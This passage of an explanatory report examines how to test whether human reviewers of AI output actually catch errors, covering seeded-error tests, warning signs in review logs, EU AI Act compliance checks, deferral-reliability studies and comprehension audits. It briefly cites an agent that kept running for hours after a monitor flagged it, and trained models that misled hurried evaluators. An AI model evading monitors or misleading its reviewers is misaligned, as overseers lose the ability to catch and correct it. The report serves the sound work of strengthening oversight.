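*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An evaluator who catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs has a *d*′ of 2.3. So does one who catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. The second evaluator catches more errors but is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. A seeding test therefore has to count false alarms, after someone has rechecked the flagged outputs for real errors that nobody planted.

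Some planted errors are easy to recognize as planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fictitious weapons inserted into airport X-ray images sometimes look unrealistic. A sentence that a manager inserts into an AI's report may also stand out by its style. Reusing mistakes the AI has actually made is safer, though it favours the kinds of mistake that people have already found.

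The mix of planted errors also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, and most organizations wouldn't know this about their own tests either.

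Suppose 30 of the company's 40 planted errors were invented references and ten were missing warnings. Evaluators caught 27 of the invented references but only three of the missing warnings. If the AI's real errors are split evenly between these two types, the expected detection rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, not the 75% measured on the planted errors. To learn the real mix, the company can have an expert slowly check a few randomly chosen reports.

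If an automatic filter chooses what people see, the seeds have to go in before the filter. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and people read about 50. If a filter passes on 60% of the seeds and reviewers catch 75% of those, the whole system catches 45%.

#### Pairing a sound case with a flawed one

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a classroom protocol for testing an AI's judgment, and parts of it would work well for testing people. Lavinda took a set of verified results from a chemistry experiment and made five altered versions, each built around one error. ChatGPT was first given a neutral request to evaluate the results, then told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked to check the data line by line.

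ChatGPT noticed three of the five errors at first and all five after the remark about the assistant. In one version, the starting liquid measured 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT initially accepted this and praised the purity of the product. After noticing the error, it gave a yield of 51.2%, when the correct figure was about 55.5%. It also raised some vague doubts about the version without errors, but kept its correct calculation.

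The test ran each case only once, with an unidentified model, so the scores are weak evidence about AI in general. But three parts of the protocol would also be useful for testing people. Pairing each flawed case with a sound version reveals evaluators who object to everything. Starting with a neutral request shows what people notice when nobody has told them to look for an error, which is how most of them work. Scoring corrections separately from detection shows whether an evaluator who spots a problem can also fix it.

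### Signs of decline in the daily records

Between tests, managers can watch the records that the work produces anyway. Every common warning sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions take less time than reading would | Evaluators approve without reading | They found a fatal error early and rejected the output | Look only at fast approvals |
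| Approval rate near 100% | Evaluators aren't checking | The AI's output is good | Have an expert recheck a random sample |
| Detection falls late in a shift | Fatigue | Harder outputs arrive late, or it was chance | Plant seeds at random times and combine several weeks |
| Identical comments | Evaluators paste a stock phrase | The AI keeps making the same mistake | See whether the comment fits the output |

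At an average reading speed, a 1,500-word report takes just over six minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after one minute can't have read it all. But a long review doesn't prove that the check was thorough, since the hurried evaluators who were misled by trained models had used their full three minutes.

An estimate of the AI's error rate shows how suspicious a run of approvals is. Suppose an evaluator who catches 75% of errors approves 200 outputs in a row. If 2% of the outputs contain an error, such a run would happen only 5% of the time, so the evaluator has probably stopped checking. If 0.2% contain an error, it would happen 74% of the time and is no cause for concern.

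When there are few seeds, chance alone can produce a drop that looks like fatigue. Suppose evaluators catch 18 of 20 seeds in the first half of their shifts and 12 of 20 in the second. If their true detection rate never changed, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about 6% of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues propose one more sign, the delay between an agent's action and the moment a person deals with it. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. Reviewers who handle 50 flags a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. A growing delay is a good sign of overload, but it can also mean that reviewers have started to look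 more carefully.

### Testing for the law and for deployment

European law requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, so someone will have to test whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers can test whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

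The checklist takes little effort, but oversight can pass it without working. The experiment measures whether oversight works, but it requires specialists, and the result may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the legal duties into concrete checks, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time. This check shows that the override works, but not that anyone would notice when to use it.

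Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This may not be strict enough, because a clear checklist result can still be wrong. Anthropic's testers had a working way to refuse each command, and most still approved the dangerous one. Running a small seeded test on every high-risk system, and larger experiments on those that do badly, would be safer.

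Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the AI and its reviewers as one system. They set a reliability target, then look for the cheapest rule for sending cases to people that still meets it. If the AI handles a share *c* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and people get a share *h* of the rest right, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

The test covered 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, and a case went to a clinician whenever the AI's stated confidence fell below a threshold. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. GPT-5.4 therefore needed about a third more human work, a difference that comparing accuracy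 alone would not have revealed.

A rule qualifies only if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability is above the target, as measured on cases the researchers hadn't used to choose the rule. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated reliability of 76.2% with very little review, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of the range was 72.5%, below the target.

The weak point is *h*, the share of referred cases that clinicians resolve. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 90% and did not measure it. They report that GPT-5.4 would fail if *h* fell below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it fell below 67.7%. A trial could test whether clinicians meet these thresholds, but it would have to use cases that the AI was unsure about, which are probably harder than average. If clinicians got 30 of 40 such cases right, their 75% success rate would be too low for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 would remain unproven because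 the confidence interval would extend down to 60%.

### Asking people to explain the work

Seeded errors suit checks in which an evaluator approves or rejects separate items. They are harder to use on a research project in which AI agents write most of the code over several weeks. For such projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the people responsible explain the work to independent auditors.

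The researchers were partly responding to a change in how people review code, which they studied in public software projects from 224 organizations involved in AI. Their main comparison excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk. Among code changes with no sign of AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed close to 80% between early 2024 and June 2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 to 1.82. Changes with signs of AI use received 1.44 comments per thousand lines. Among the bulk accounts, the review rate fell from about half to 20%, though it fell much less in projects that were active throughout.

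The drop in comments per line probably exaggerates the loss of attention, because the changes also got longer. The published totals work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026 where there was no sign of AI use, a fall of about a quarter. Reviewers may also leave routine remarks to AI tools, whose comments the study didn't count.

In a comprehension audit, the auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call a meeting at short notice. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find their way around the files but not to answer questions. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. For each important question, at least one person on the team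 must be able to answer. The auditors then give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team shows adequate understanding of everything the auditors examined.
- **Conditional pass:** there is a gap in a less critical part, and the team has a deadline to fix it.
- **Failure:** there is a significant gap in something important, and any release that depends on the work stops until the team has fixed it.

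After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. In an invented example, a team explains its testing software well but wrongly says the software leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. The code gives those runs the median score for whatever they didn't complete, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every change. In another invented example, an engineer can't justify excluding an odd result but understands what was done, and the team passes. A pass therefore means that people understand the work, which may still be wrong.

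Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>). At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognize every failure. Auditors who find one failure also learn little about how common failures are, since one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 27%.

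Nobody has tried the scheme at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading criteria need refinement in real use. The scheme would also use the time it is meant to protect, that of people who know enough to review the code themselves. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 auditor hours per audit.

If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors had missed the gaps. To find out which, the company could follow Lavinda's pairing of sound and flawed cases by including a few people who had read only an AI's summary of a project and checking whether the auditors failed them.

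### Deciding what to do with the results

Before running the tests, the organization should write down what it will do in response to each possible result, because lowering the target is tempting once the results are known. It also helps to run the seeded test twice with similar seeds, once under the normal deadline and once with as much time as evaluators want.

| Detection under the normal deadline | Detection with unlimited time | Likely problem | Response |
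| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enough | High enough | None found | Keep the procedure and test it again after changes |
| Too low | High enough | Too little time | Add evaluators or check fewer outputs |
| Too low | Too low | The procedure, or the evaluators' expertise | Redesign the check or find people with the right knowledge |
| Interval includes the target | Either | Too few seeds | Plant more, and treat the check as failing wherever errors are irreversible |

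If detection is good early in a shift and reliably worse later, shorter shifts are the obvious response, and those take more staff.

Whether an organization should suspend use of the AI's output depends on how much harm undetected errors could do while it fixes the checking procedure. If the whole interval for the detection rate lies below the required rate and an error could do severe or irreversible harm, the organization should stop using the output until a new check passes. If errors are easy to reverse, it can keep using the output while it fixes the procedure, provided the output is still worth using at the measured detection rate.

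Suspension can also be partial. The company whose evaluators caught 30 of 40 seeds has a limit of 0.2% and should plan on catching 60%, the lower end of its interval. It can then keep releasing the kinds of report of which at most 0.5% contain a serious error before checking, but should hold back the rest. If its seeds underrepresented omissions, even 60% may be too optimistic.

Each new trial needs new seeded errors, because evaluators may remember the old ones. The company also has to test again when it changes the model, even if the new model is better, because the new model's errors may be rarer and of a different kind.
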